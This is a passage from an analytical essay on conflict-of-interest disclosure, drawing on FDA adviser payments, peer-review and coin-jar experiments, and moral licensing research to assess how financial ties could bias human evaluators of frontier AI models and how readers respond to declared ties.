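Even a complete and honest declaration covers only ties that exist when the person signs it. In *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for Science (2018), the journalist Charles Piller examined 107 doctors who had sat on FDA committees and voted on 28 drugs that the agency approved between 2008 and 2014. He used Open Payments data for 2013 to 2016 to add up what the doctors later received from the makers of those drugs and from competing firms. Forty had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support. Of those 40, 26 had received more than $100,000, including seven who had received more than $1 million.

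One of them was Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted in 2010 to approve AstraZeneca's heart drug Brilinta. AstraZeneca and competing firms later paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for consulting, fees and accommodation. Halperin said the prospect of such payments had not influenced his vote, but he agreed that expecting a reward could bias people.

The investigation does not show that companies rewarded advisers for their votes. It had no comparison group of similar specialists who had never advised the FDA, and companies would probably have hired many of these doctors anyway. Its totals also include research money paid to the doctors' institutions. But an adviser who has watched her predecessors get consulting work may expect the same without anyone offering it. The FDA asked advisers to name any prospective employer, but not to declare payments they only expected.

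Piller also looked for earlier ties among the 17 advisers who later received the most. In journal articles from around the time of the vote, 11 of them had acknowledged support from a competitor, and five of those had also acknowledged support from the drug's maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of this support. *Science* asked the FDA for three advisers' declarations, but the agency could not find two and refused to release the third on privacy grounds. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the advisers had left out the ties or the FDA had seen them and decided they did not matter.

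The same problem affects permanent staff. Of 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on the 28 approvals and then left for new jobs, 11 were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. Piller's team found these moves through web searches and LinkedIn. An AI evaluator who joins the company she has just tested would be just as easy to find, but only after readers had relied on her report. Her former employer could publish such moves for a year or two after each evaluation, so that readers could at least reconsider the old reports.

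### What could serve as a check in AI

AI has no counterpart to Open Payments. No public database lists former employees' shares in private AI companies, or the contracts they signed when they left. Lisa Cosgrove, who studies the financial ties of psychiatrists, found that her research took far longer before Open Payments existed, according to The Hospitalist. Anyone who wanted to check an AI evaluator's declaration today would have to do what she did then and piece it together from scattered records:

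- **Career histories.** LinkedIn pages, old staff lists and the author lists of company papers show who worked where and when. They do not show shares or contracts, but someone who spent three years at OpenAI was probably given equity, and an evaluator that sees no mention of it on her form can ask.
- **Stock market filings.** These name directors, senior executives and the largest shareholders. The reporters who investigated Baselga used one to find that a medical equipment company had paid him $260,000 in 2017 to sit on its board. An ordinary former employee of Anthropic would not appear in its filings.
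- **Tax filings by non-profits.** In the US these are public and give the pay of senior staff, including large severance payments.
- **Other declarations.** A researcher may have listed a tie in a journal article and left it off an evaluator's form. Science used journal articles in this way to find ties that the FDA had not made public.

None of these would reveal a non-disparagement clause. Only the person who signed it and the company are sure to have a copy.

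The most useful check would be to ask the company, as Grassley did. A private AI company knows who owns its shares and which former employees are still bound by exit agreements. An evaluator could require new staff to let their old employers confirm both in writing. The company would have little reason to invent a tie, but it might refuse to answer, and relying on its cooperation would be awkward if the evaluator was also testing it. The check is weaker for a listed company, which may not know its investors' names because they usually hold their shares through a broker. A recent brokerage statement would then be better evidence.

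An evaluator could start these checks without waiting for a law. Medical journals said they lacked the resources to check thousands of authors, but the team that METR sent to Anthropic had six people. A public database would need legislation, and Open Payments suggests that the AI companies should have to do the reporting, with the people they paid able to correct mistakes. The database would also have to cover private companies from the start. If it copied Open Payments' exemption for companies with no approved product, it could miss the ties that matter most, as happened with Baselga, who declined to say how much he had received from some of his biotech start-ups.

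## Whether readers allow for a declared tie

Even if an AI company confirmed every tie on an evaluator's form, readers would still have to decide how much less to trust her report. Premise 3 of the case for disclosure is that readers will notice the declared ties and adjust their trust by roughly the right amount. Researchers have tested how doctors, economists, journal reviewers, patients and blog readers respond to declared ties. Some of these people ignored the ties, and others rejected good work because of them.

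### The right size of discount

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe, and then an evaluator approves it. A good evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Of 100 such models, 70 are safe and 30 are unsafe, so she approves 63 safe models and 6 unsafe ones. Her approval should raise the reader's estimate to 63 in 69, or about 91%.

Now suppose that she owns shares in the company, and that this leads her to approve 50% of unsafe models. She still approves 63 safe models, but now 15 unsafe ones, so her approval should raise the estimate only to 63 in 78, or about 81%. Readers learn from the declaration that she owns shares, but not that she approves 50% of unsafe models. A reader who guesses 30% will put the chance that the model is safe at about 88%, and one who guesses 80% will put it at about 72%.

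Some evaluators with shares will not be biased. If half of the evaluators with shares approve 50% of unsafe models and the other half still approve 20%, a reader who can't tell them apart should assume a rate of 35%, which gives an estimate of about 86%. That estimate is right on average, but too high for the biased evaluators and too low for the others.

The discount also has a limit. If an evaluator approved unsafe models as often as safe ones, her approval would be no evidence either way, and the estimate would stay at 70%. A reader whose estimate falls below 70% is treating her approval as evidence that the model is unsafe, which makes sense only if the company's choice of a friendly evaluator suggests that it had something to hide.

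A tie can make criticism more convincing. Suppose the shares also lead her to approve 98% of safe models. She then rejects 1.4 of the 70 safe models and 15 of the 30 unsafe ones, so her rejection should lower the estimated chance that a model is safe to about 9%. The evaluator without shares rejects 7 safe models and 24 unsafe ones, so a rejection from that evaluator should lower it only to about 23%. Readers who trust everything a shareholder writes a little less will therefore give too little weight to her criticism of her own company.

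### Doctors who read about imaginary drugs

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2012. They asked 269 internists to read abstracts of trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the NIH, or did not mention funding. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

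The doctors recognised good methods and had more confidence in the stronger trials, but they also marked down company-funded trials. MDedge's *Just say no industry sponsored studies* reported that they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug from an industry-funded trial than one from a trial with no funding statement, and half as likely to prescribe it as one from an NIH-funded trial. These are changes in odds, so if 50% of doctors would have prescribed a drug when the trial had no funding statement, about 40% would have prescribed it when told that a company had funded the trial.

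Low rigour reduced the odds of prescribing by 36% compared with medium rigour, and industry funding had nearly as large an effect. Industry funding also lowered the doctors' opinion of the best trials about as much as that of the worst. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. The journal's editor agreed in an editorial called *Believe the data*, but the *Skeptical Physicians* article argued that the doctors were right to be wary.

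Later evidence partly supports both sides. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 medical papers on industry sponsorship. In randomised trials, sponsored studies had 1.26 times the odds of a result that favoured the company. In observational studies, which have no random assignment and leave researchers more choices, they had 22.4 times the odds. If half of unsponsored studies favour the product, those ratios imply that 56% of sponsored trials and 96% of sponsored observational studies do. Companies may have funded studies of products that were likely to do well in both groups, but a reader who applies the same discount to both is almost certainly wrong about at least one. The doctors were right to discount industry-funded studies, but they should have discounted the rigorous trials less.

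Two similar experiments found little or no effect of disclosing funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read an abstract about an imaginary antipsychotic. A funding statement did not change how credible or relevant they found the trial, despite their stated views of the industry. They were more critical when the result was positive, and those who saw company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

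The doctors in Kesselheim's study may have been more sceptical than they would be at work, because they knew what the researchers were interested in and read several abstracts in a row with different funding statements. An ordinary reader sees one declaration at a time, usually at the end of the document.

### Reviewers and patients who ignored the ties

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, avoided that problem by running their experiment at a working journal. Between 2014 and 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 1,480 manuscripts to outside experts, and 838 reviewers took part. The researchers emailed the authors' declarations to about half of the reviewers within a day of sending them the manuscript. Most manuscripts had at least one reviewer who saw the declarations and one who did not, so the researchers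 could compare scores for the same manuscript.

The declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a five-point scale of how desirable the paper was for publication, the average score was 2.74 from reviewers who saw the declarations and 2.70 from those who did not. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Reviewers who saw a declared conflict therefore scored the papers slightly higher, not lower as they would if they were discounting them, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (-0.05 to 0.26) excludes a drop of more than 0.05 points. Editors had said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

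Inattention explains little of this, because 78% of the informed reviewers who answered a follow-up survey remembered the declarations. They considered conflicts important and strongly believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked them what scores they would have given without the information, their answers were almost identical to their actual scores. Of 221 informed reviewers, 81% said the declaration had not affected their written report at all.

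Some of these reviewers may have had good reason not to react. Only 115 of the 525 papers with conflicts reported commercial funding, while 140 reported government funding, which many reviewers would reasonably ignore. Scores were also nearly equal for the commercially funded papers alone, but there were too few of these papers to rule out a modest discount. The reviewers could also check the methods themselves, since they had the whole manuscript. Still, they were wrong to be confident that they were correcting for conflicts, because as a group they made no correction.

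John and colleagues suspect that reviewers did not know what to do with authors' disclosed conflicts. A reviewer who learns that an author took money from a company could recommend rejection, check the statistics more carefully or ask for another opinion, and no journal had specified which to do. They suggest that editors could assign an extra reviewer or a methods specialist to papers with serious conflicts, so that individual readers would not have to guess how much to discount the findings.

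Patients reacted to disclosure no more than the reviewers did. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,903 patients at a large American teaching hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients got the usual reminder letter, and others got a letter that also described the doctor's payments. Some versions of the second letter explained the risks or benefits of such relationships.

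Patients who received letters with the extra information missed or cancelled no more appointments than the others. Of the 1,276 patients surveyed after an appointment, 867 replied. Those who had received the information knew more about their doctor's ties, but trusted the doctor and the hospital just as much. Explaining the risks made no difference.

A patient who distrusts her doctor has to find another one, possibly while ill, so it may be sensible to keep the appointment despite her doubts. That explains the attendance figures better than it explains why trust did not change. A reader of an AI evaluation can become more sceptical without that trouble, but she may know as little as the patients did about how much a payment matters.

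Readers who allow for a declared tie can still allow too little for it. In a well-known experiment, people guessing the value of a jar of coins discounted the estimate of an adviser with a conflict of interest, but not by enough.

### A tie that looks like a qualification

Declaring a tie can even increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments with blog posts. The declarations were short, clear and conspicuous, but readers also had the rest of the post to think about. Readers who saw a declaration trusted the blogger more than those who did not, and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor. They seem to have assumed that a company would pay only someone who knew the subject. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about what the declaration meant.

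AI evaluators are especially likely to benefit from this, because "former OpenAI researcher" is both a declaration of a tie and a credential, and the credential may be deserved. Suppose a former OpenAI researcher's experience would let her cut the share of unsafe models she approves from 20% to 10%, but her OpenAI shares push it back up to 20%. Her approval is then exactly as reliable as that of an evaluator with neither the experience nor the shares. Readers who give her credit for her years at OpenAI, but forget that she also got her shares there, will trust her approval too much.

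Readers can easily mistake a declaration for praise if it only names a former employer. That is harder to do if the declaration also states a remaining financial interest, as in "She worked at OpenAI for three years and still owns shares worth about $1,000,000."

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is to reject sound work because its author has a tie. Most experiments can't detect this error because they use imaginary trials, and nobody knows how much readers should trust those. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) solved this problem by making the right answer obvious. In its first experiment, 374 participants chose between two lotteries, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. An adviser always recommended the better one. Half the participants also learned that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they took the advice.

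The better lottery was chosen by 93% of participants without the declaration and 85% with it, so some people turned down good advice because the adviser gained from it too. The share who wanted a different adviser next time rose from 14% to 33%. The stakes were small, since only two participants would win a prize. But the effect persisted among participants who could see every possible outcome of both lotteries and didn't need to trust the adviser.

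Sah and Feiler explain this as a judgement about character. People ask what sort of adviser would accept such a bonus and conclude that she is less honest. In their later experiments, the penalty shrank if participants learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. When the adviser recommended the option that earned her nothing, the declaration gave people a reason to trust her more.

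An evaluator who holds shares only because the company won't let her sell, as Barnes once did, could therefore protect her reputation by saying so. Being unable to sell doesn't make her less honest, but readers should be careful about what they conclude from her explanation, because she still loses as much from a damaging report as someone who kept the shares by choice.

Barrios and colleagues estimated how strong such reactions are by surveying 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from the top of the profession. Participants said how much they believed a series of findings, then learned of a tie and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. The researchers converted verbal answers into numbers (counting "seriously" reduced trust as a 50% fall, for example), so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages.

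For two scientific findings, one of them about a drug, trust fell by 42% to 44% in all three groups. That looks excessive compared with the medical evidence, in which sponsored studies of all kinds had 1.39 times the usual odds of favouring the sponsor. Suppose half of all drugs work, and unsponsored studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result then has an 80% chance of working. Multiplying the odds of a favourable result by 1.39 raises the share of favourable results from 50% to 58%. Even if all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, the chance would fall only to 69%, a relative drop of about 14%.

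The size of a payment had little effect on readers' trust. Trust in a study of a trading strategy fell by 37% when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee, and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. Readers may be right to react this strongly to the smaller fee, since the auditors in Bazerman and Moore's experiments slanted their valuations for very small rewards. But an evaluator who sells 99% of her shares may gain little trust by doing so.

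### Trust in people without ties

Readers who don't know which evaluators have a tie may trust all of them a little less. If 40% of evaluators own shares in the company and nobody declares it, a reader should respond to any approval with an estimate of about 87%. That is four points lower than if the reader knew the evaluator owned no shares.

Barrios and colleagues allow for this in their estimates. If readers expect a share λ of papers to have conflicts, and trust falls by r when they learn that a particular paper has one, then that paper is worth less than an identical one without a conflict by

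r / (1 − λ(1 − r)).

Researchers found potential conflicts in 39% of the articles in a leading economics journal. If readers expect conflicts at that rate, and trust an article 28% less after reading a declaration, the full loss of trust from a conflict is 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or about 39%. The 28% fall understates the loss because readers had already allowed for a possible conflict before they read the declaration.

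In principle, disclosure restores the credibility of people without ties. That works only if readers believe a declaration that lists no ties, and just 2% of the economists thought their colleagues disclosed conflicts appropriately.

### Who reads AI evaluations

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how declared ties affect trust in AI evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to companies' own assessments, and even to direct government testing. The polling doesn't show how they would react on learning that an independent expert owned shares in an AI company. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes studies of AI auditing and certification, including interviews with auditors about how to build the right amount of trust. Evidence from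 other fields is still the best guide, and it differs for different readers.

Expert readers of AI evaluations, such as researchers and the technical staff of government institutes, most resemble the journal reviewers and economists. Some evidence suggests that experts do discount work with declared conflicts in practice. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that articles with declared conflicts were less likely to be recommended to family doctors. Barrios and colleagues put the difference at between 7% and 16.5%. The paper also found that when a journal's new policy led authors to declare a conflict, citations to their earlier articles fell.

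Economists also considered whether a study agreed with its author's known position, which the public overlooked. When a study's author had written a book on the benefits of higher taxes, economists trusted the study 5% less if it agreed with the book and 4% more if the two conflicted. The public trusted it 19% less either way. So experts are more likely to see why a shareholder's criticism of her own company deserves extra weight.

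Survey respondents reacted most strongly to control over publication. When a company had supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper, trust fell by 55% among economists and 46% among the public. When the company had waived that right, economists' trust rose by about 20%, but the public's hardly changed. METR's footnotes on what OpenAI could and could not block are therefore likely to matter a good deal to specialists, but much less to anyone else.

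Expert readers are lenient towards conflicts of interest in their own field. Financial economists cut their trust in the trading study by 15% when its author had received $1 million, while economists who study competition between companies cut theirs by 36%. When the study was about a supermarket merger and its author had been a paid expert witness for a company, the competition specialists cut their trust by 23% and the financial economists by 39%. Neither group had started with less trust in its own field's findings, so neither was already allowing for the conflicts. Many people qualified to check an AI evaluation have worked for an AI company, and they may be similarly lenient about a colleague's shares in one.

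That leniency does little harm when the evidence is public, because an expert can rerun the test or dispute the analysis. It does more harm when a company has redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's November assessment, and readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

The public will mostly hear about evaluations through the press, and a short news story may leave out the declaration or reduce it to a job title. The blog experiments suggest that a job title could raise trust. People who notice a tie may overreact, since trust in the economics questions fell by 34% among the public, compared with 25% among the top economists. It is not known whether journalists judge ties more accurately. Barrios and colleagues tried to survey business journalists, but got only 184 replies and left them out.

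The experiments did not test legislators either. Legislators have staff who can ask what a tie involves, but they also have political reasons to believe some findings and not others. In the survey, Republicans distrusted Democratic authors regardless of the findings, while Democrats believed results they liked despite a conflict of interest. A legislator who opposes a safety bill could cite an evaluator's old shares to dismiss an alarming report, and ignore the same shares when the report is reassuring.

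*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) takes the more hopeful view that people weigh an adviser's motives sensibly when deciding what to learn. That may hold when the incentive is simple and easy to see, unlike vested equity that its owner can't sell or a right to redact that the company may never have used.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks authors to report all support, including free access to models, and to flag any from a company whose product they are testing. If AI evaluators follow it, researchers will soon have more declarations to study. An experiment could give readers the same evaluation with and without such a declaration. It should use models whose faults are known, because otherwise nobody could tell whether readers had discounted the findings too much or too little.

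## How disclosure can make advice more biased

Most experiments on readers keep the advice the same and vary only the declaration of a tie. Outside the laboratory, the adviser also knows about the declaration and may give different advice because of it. A much-cited experiment with jars of coins suggests that declaring a tie can itself make the advice worse, contrary to premise 4 of the case for disclosure.

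### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess how much money was in six jars. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details. Of the 147 undergraduates, some were estimators and the rest were advisers. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, averaging $18.16. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator, so neither knew who the other was.

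An estimator earned $5 for an answer within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if the error was more than $5. The advisers' pay differed between three conditions:

- **Shared interest.** The adviser earned more if the estimator was accurate, and the form told the estimator so.
- **Hidden conflict.** The adviser earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for an answer more than $5 too high. The form did not mention this.
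- **Declared conflict.** The adviser's pay was the same as with a hidden conflict, but a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator about it.

Advisers also recorded what they privately thought each jar was worth, and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. This let the researchers tell exaggeration from honest mistakes.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Declared conflict |
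|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested values $7.10 above what they privately believed when their conflict of interest was disclosed, compared with $3.32 when it was hidden (p < 0.05). Disclosure seems to have made estimators more suspicious, since the gap between the advice and their own answers grew by about $2.50 (p = 0.11). But the advice had risen by $4, so estimators did not discount it enough to offset the increase.

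Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' pay by 24% (p = 0.07) and cut the estimators' pay by 21% (p = 0.052). Both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Disclosure also increased the estimators' errors, and that result was significant (p < 0.01).

Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth. When the conflict was declared, the average estimate was $18.14, almost exactly right. Estimators still earned less than when it was not, because their individual estimates were less accurate. Presumably some ignored the warning and others overreacted to it. The researchers also measured errors against what advisers with no conflict privately believed the jars were worth, and again found larger errors when the conflict was declared.

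### House prices and later replications

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed this up with a more familiar task, estimating the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which had 261 participants and used four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Only the advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers who had to declare a conflict copied out the warning by hand.

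Advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates when their conflict was hidden and $51,562 above when it was disclosed. This time, estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice significantly more, by about $14,000, but the advice had risen by about $19,000. With disclosure, the estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house (p < 0.05). The advisers' pay rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

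In both experiments, the researchers announced the true values during the later rounds, but this did not noticeably help the estimators. A few rounds may not be enough to learn how much an adviser exaggerates.

A direct replication of the house experiment also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. It found little or no effect on the estimators' answers, but estimators earned less with disclosure when the two studies were combined. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a version in which 97 pairs estimated the number of filled dots on a grid. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*, advisers who had to disclose their conflict again gave more biased advice and earned more at their clients' expense. These advisers could not avoid the conflict, and people respond differently to a duty to disclose when they can.

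### Moral licensing

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a declaration. One is moral licensing, which means feeling freer to act badly after doing something that seems honest or good. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may think it is fair once that person has been warned.

In one of the 2011 studies, participants judged it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It shows that people accept disclosure as an excuse for misleading advice, but not that they give more of it after disclosing. In an experiment with practising company directors, reported in *Preventing Disclosure-Induced Moral Licensing* (2023), greater transparency seemed to license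 more biased decisions, so the effect may not be limited to students playing a game.

The evidence for moral licensing in general is weak. In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated a random selection of published experiments with larger samples. Don Moore, one of the three coin-jar researchers, took part. Licensing appeared in 73% of the 25 original findings but in only 8% of the repeats. Another 72% of the repeats showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite, in which people who had started well continued to behave well. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* pooled earlier studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One correction method left no effect and the other a small one (0.18 standard deviations). A meta-analysis by Rotella, Jung and Chinn found strong support for licensing only when other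 people were watching, which suggests that it has more to do with reputation than with conscience.

These results weaken the coin-jar explanation less than they seem to. In most of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues repeated, people did, recalled or imagined something good, such as choosing a green product, and researchers then looked for worse behaviour in another task. The coin-jar advisers had done nothing generous, since the researchers made the declaration for them. Their excuse would have been that the estimator had been warned and was now responsible for the result. That excuse could make advice more biased even if doing good never makes people feel free to behave badly, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of studies on disclosure, with little support from the wider literature.

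### Exaggerating to offset a discount

The other reason is strategic. If an adviser expects a warned client to discount the advice, she can exaggerate it more to compensate.

Suppose an estimator thinks a jar is worth $18, and his adviser wants him to say $21. If he gives her advice three quarters of the weight and his own guess one quarter, she has to suggest $22. If she expects that declaring her interest will cut the weight on her advice to a half, she has to suggest $24. An estimator who reacts as she expects will still say $21, so the declaration neither helps nor hurts him. One who ignores the declaration will say $22.50, and one who gives her advice only a quarter of the weight will say $19.50. This exaggeration therefore hurts the people who pay least attention to declarations.

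Loewenstein and colleagues admit that the idea is logically odd, because a completely selfish adviser would exaggerate as much as she could from the start and have nothing left to add after disclosure. Exaggerating more after disclosure makes sense only for an adviser who limits how far she is willing to mislead people.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. When Cain and colleagues tested it separately, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected a warned client to dismiss anything that looked inflated. Which group is larger in practice probably depends on how easily the client can recognise an inflated claim.

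Clients may also be unable to discount advice properly even when they try. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others read that it was random. Their answers moved towards the figure they had seen, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

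### Pressure on the recipient

Disclosure can also lead people to follow advice that they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which an adviser recommended one of two lotteries to a stranger. The stranger could see every prize in nearly all of the experiments. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people preferred it in a trial run. Advisers with a conflict of interest won a prize only if the stranger chose lottery B.

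In the first experiment, 42% of people chose the worse lottery when the adviser's conflict was hidden, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it in writing. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Raising the top prize to $50 did not reduce this effect, as 30% chose the worse lottery without disclosure and 75% with it.

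The researchers suggest two sources of this pressure. One is that a declaration such as "I get nothing if you choose A" can sound like a request for a favour. The other is a fear of giving offence, because rejecting the advice after a declaration seems to imply that the adviser is corrupt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that this fear persisted whether the declaration was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small. It was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the declaration.

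Several changes reduced the pressure in the lottery experiments:

- **A third party disclosed the conflict.** The share choosing the worse lottery was 77% when the adviser declared the conflict, 60% when the researchers did so and the adviser knew about it, and 43% when the adviser did not know.
- **People decided in private.** With a declared conflict, 42% chose the worse lottery if the adviser had left before they decided.
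- **People could change their minds.** Of those who had to decide in front of an adviser with a declared conflict, 71% chose the worse lottery at first. Once the adviser had gone, that fell to 41%.

None of these changes made disclosure clearly better than saying nothing. Among people who decided in private, only 12% chose the worse lottery when the conflict was hidden, compared with 42% when it was declared. The best result for third-party disclosure was 43%, about the same as the 42% in the first experiment when the conflict was hidden, though the prizes differed slightly. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) still recommends third-party disclosure and time to think, which is sensible where disclosure is required.

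These experiments also bear on moral licensing. If the stranger chose lottery B, the adviser could play either lottery. In the first experiment, 33% of advisers who had recommended B without disclosing their conflict took A for themselves, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it (p = 0.045). Those who had disclosed seem to have been more comfortable contradicting their own advice. The difference was in the same direction in the second experiment but was not significant. Disclosure did not significantly change which lottery the advisers recommended in any of the experiments, although most were already recommending the worse one, so few could have switched to it.

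### Experiments in which disclosure did no harm or helped

The coin-jar advisers were anonymous, had no profession, and risked nothing by misleading people. Other researchers have changed these conditions.

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, first reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure, but it shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and advisers built reputations. They also found a possible benefit of leaving conflicts undisclosed, since it helped reputations form. Reputation does not always protect people, though. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let clients choose their advisers on the basis of past advice. Competition for clients kept bias low until the researchers introduced disclosure, after which advisers slanted their advice in ways clients struggled to detect.

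Bryan Church and Xi Kuang tested penalties in 2009. According to Sah and colleagues' summary of the results, disclosure can reduce bias if clients can punish advisers, and making advice easier to reject also limits the harm. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that punishment would work in most real settings, because people seldom find out that advice was biased, or find out too late. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosing advisers' interests neither hurt nor helped.

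The most direct challenge comes from Sah, one of the researchers behind the lottery experiments. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could increase or decrease bias because it made advisers think about what people in their position were supposed to do. They gave less biased advice if the norm was to put clients first and more biased advice if it was to look after themselves. Research participants who are only playing an adviser tend to follow the self-interested norm. This may explain much of the coin-jar result, because that game offered cash prizes for misleading people and did little to remind participants of professional duty.

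Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments with favourable results are unrealistic. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most professionals with conflicts of interest believe what they say, as the auditors in Moore and Bazerman's experiments seem to have done. A norm of putting clients first can do little to change the advice of someone who thinks she already follows it, but it could still help an adviser who knows she is slanting her advice, or who checks it when reminded of the norm.

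The results on both sides are compatible. Disclosure seems to do the most harm when the adviser is anonymous and the client can't check the advice, and the least when the adviser has professional standards and something to lose.

### What to expect from AI evaluators

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on AI evaluators, so the predictions that follow are inferences. They depend on how closely an AI evaluation resembles the coin-jar task, and the two differ in several ways.

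Advisers in the coin-jar experiment gave a single number and no reasons. AI evaluators usually publish their methods and results, which rival researchers, journalists and the companies' opponents can criticize. Evaluators have little freedom to bias a test score, but they have more when choosing which tests to run and how worrying to call the results. When the company redacts the evidence, their reports become more like the coin-jar advisers' unexplained numbers.

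The estimators also learned the true values, at least in the later rounds. Koch and Schmidt's result applies only if readers can eventually tell good evaluations from bad ones. If an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe, the mistake may take years to show, or never show if nobody misuses the model. METR evaluates the same companies repeatedly and publishes under its own name, so it has a reputation to protect, but it also relies on those companies' goodwill for access.

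**Moral licensing** is plausible, mainly in what an evaluator leaves out. Suppose she has promised not to criticise a company. Before declaring the promise, she might have felt obliged to hint at a problem or withdraw from the project. Afterwards, she may feel free to omit the problem because she thinks readers know not to take her silence as approval. This is harmful only if readers miss or misunderstand the declaration. Rotella and colleagues' finding is a reason for concern, since a public declaration has an audience. But many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and Sah's results suggest that a declaration could remind them why. An evaluation organisation could encourage this by having staff declare their ties on the same page on which they affirm their duty to report what they find.

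An evaluator who discloses a tie may exaggerate her advice because she expects her audience to discount it. This is less likely in a published report, where an inflated claim could ruin her reputation. There she may well be harsher than the evidence warrants, to show that she is independent, which would also mislead readers. Private briefings are riskier. If an evaluator expects a legislator to discount her reassurance because of her shares, she could leave out her caveats, and nobody outside the room could correct her.

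Pressure to comply could affect an evaluator's colleagues, though it should hardly affect someone who reads her evaluation at home and never meets her. Once she has declared a tie to the company, a colleague reviewing her draft may hesitate to challenge a favourable passage because the challenge would look like an accusation. Officials are in a similar position when an adviser declares a conflict at the start of a meeting, as Holden Karnofsky regularly did. That was more open than saying nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone deferred to him because of it. But the experiments suggest it would be better for someone else to circulate the declaration beforehand and for the officials to decide after the adviser has left.

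Working in a team offers partial protection, because colleagues without ties can object. But Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew that a second adviser was available, and Cain's dissertation cites research in which groups behaved more selfishly towards outsiders than individuals did. Comparing evaluators can help readers, but only under narrow conditions. In the last of the 2011 studies, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the comparison helped only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. The organisations in OpenAI's pilot will seldom meet these conditions, because they are studying different things, as METR and Goodfire are.

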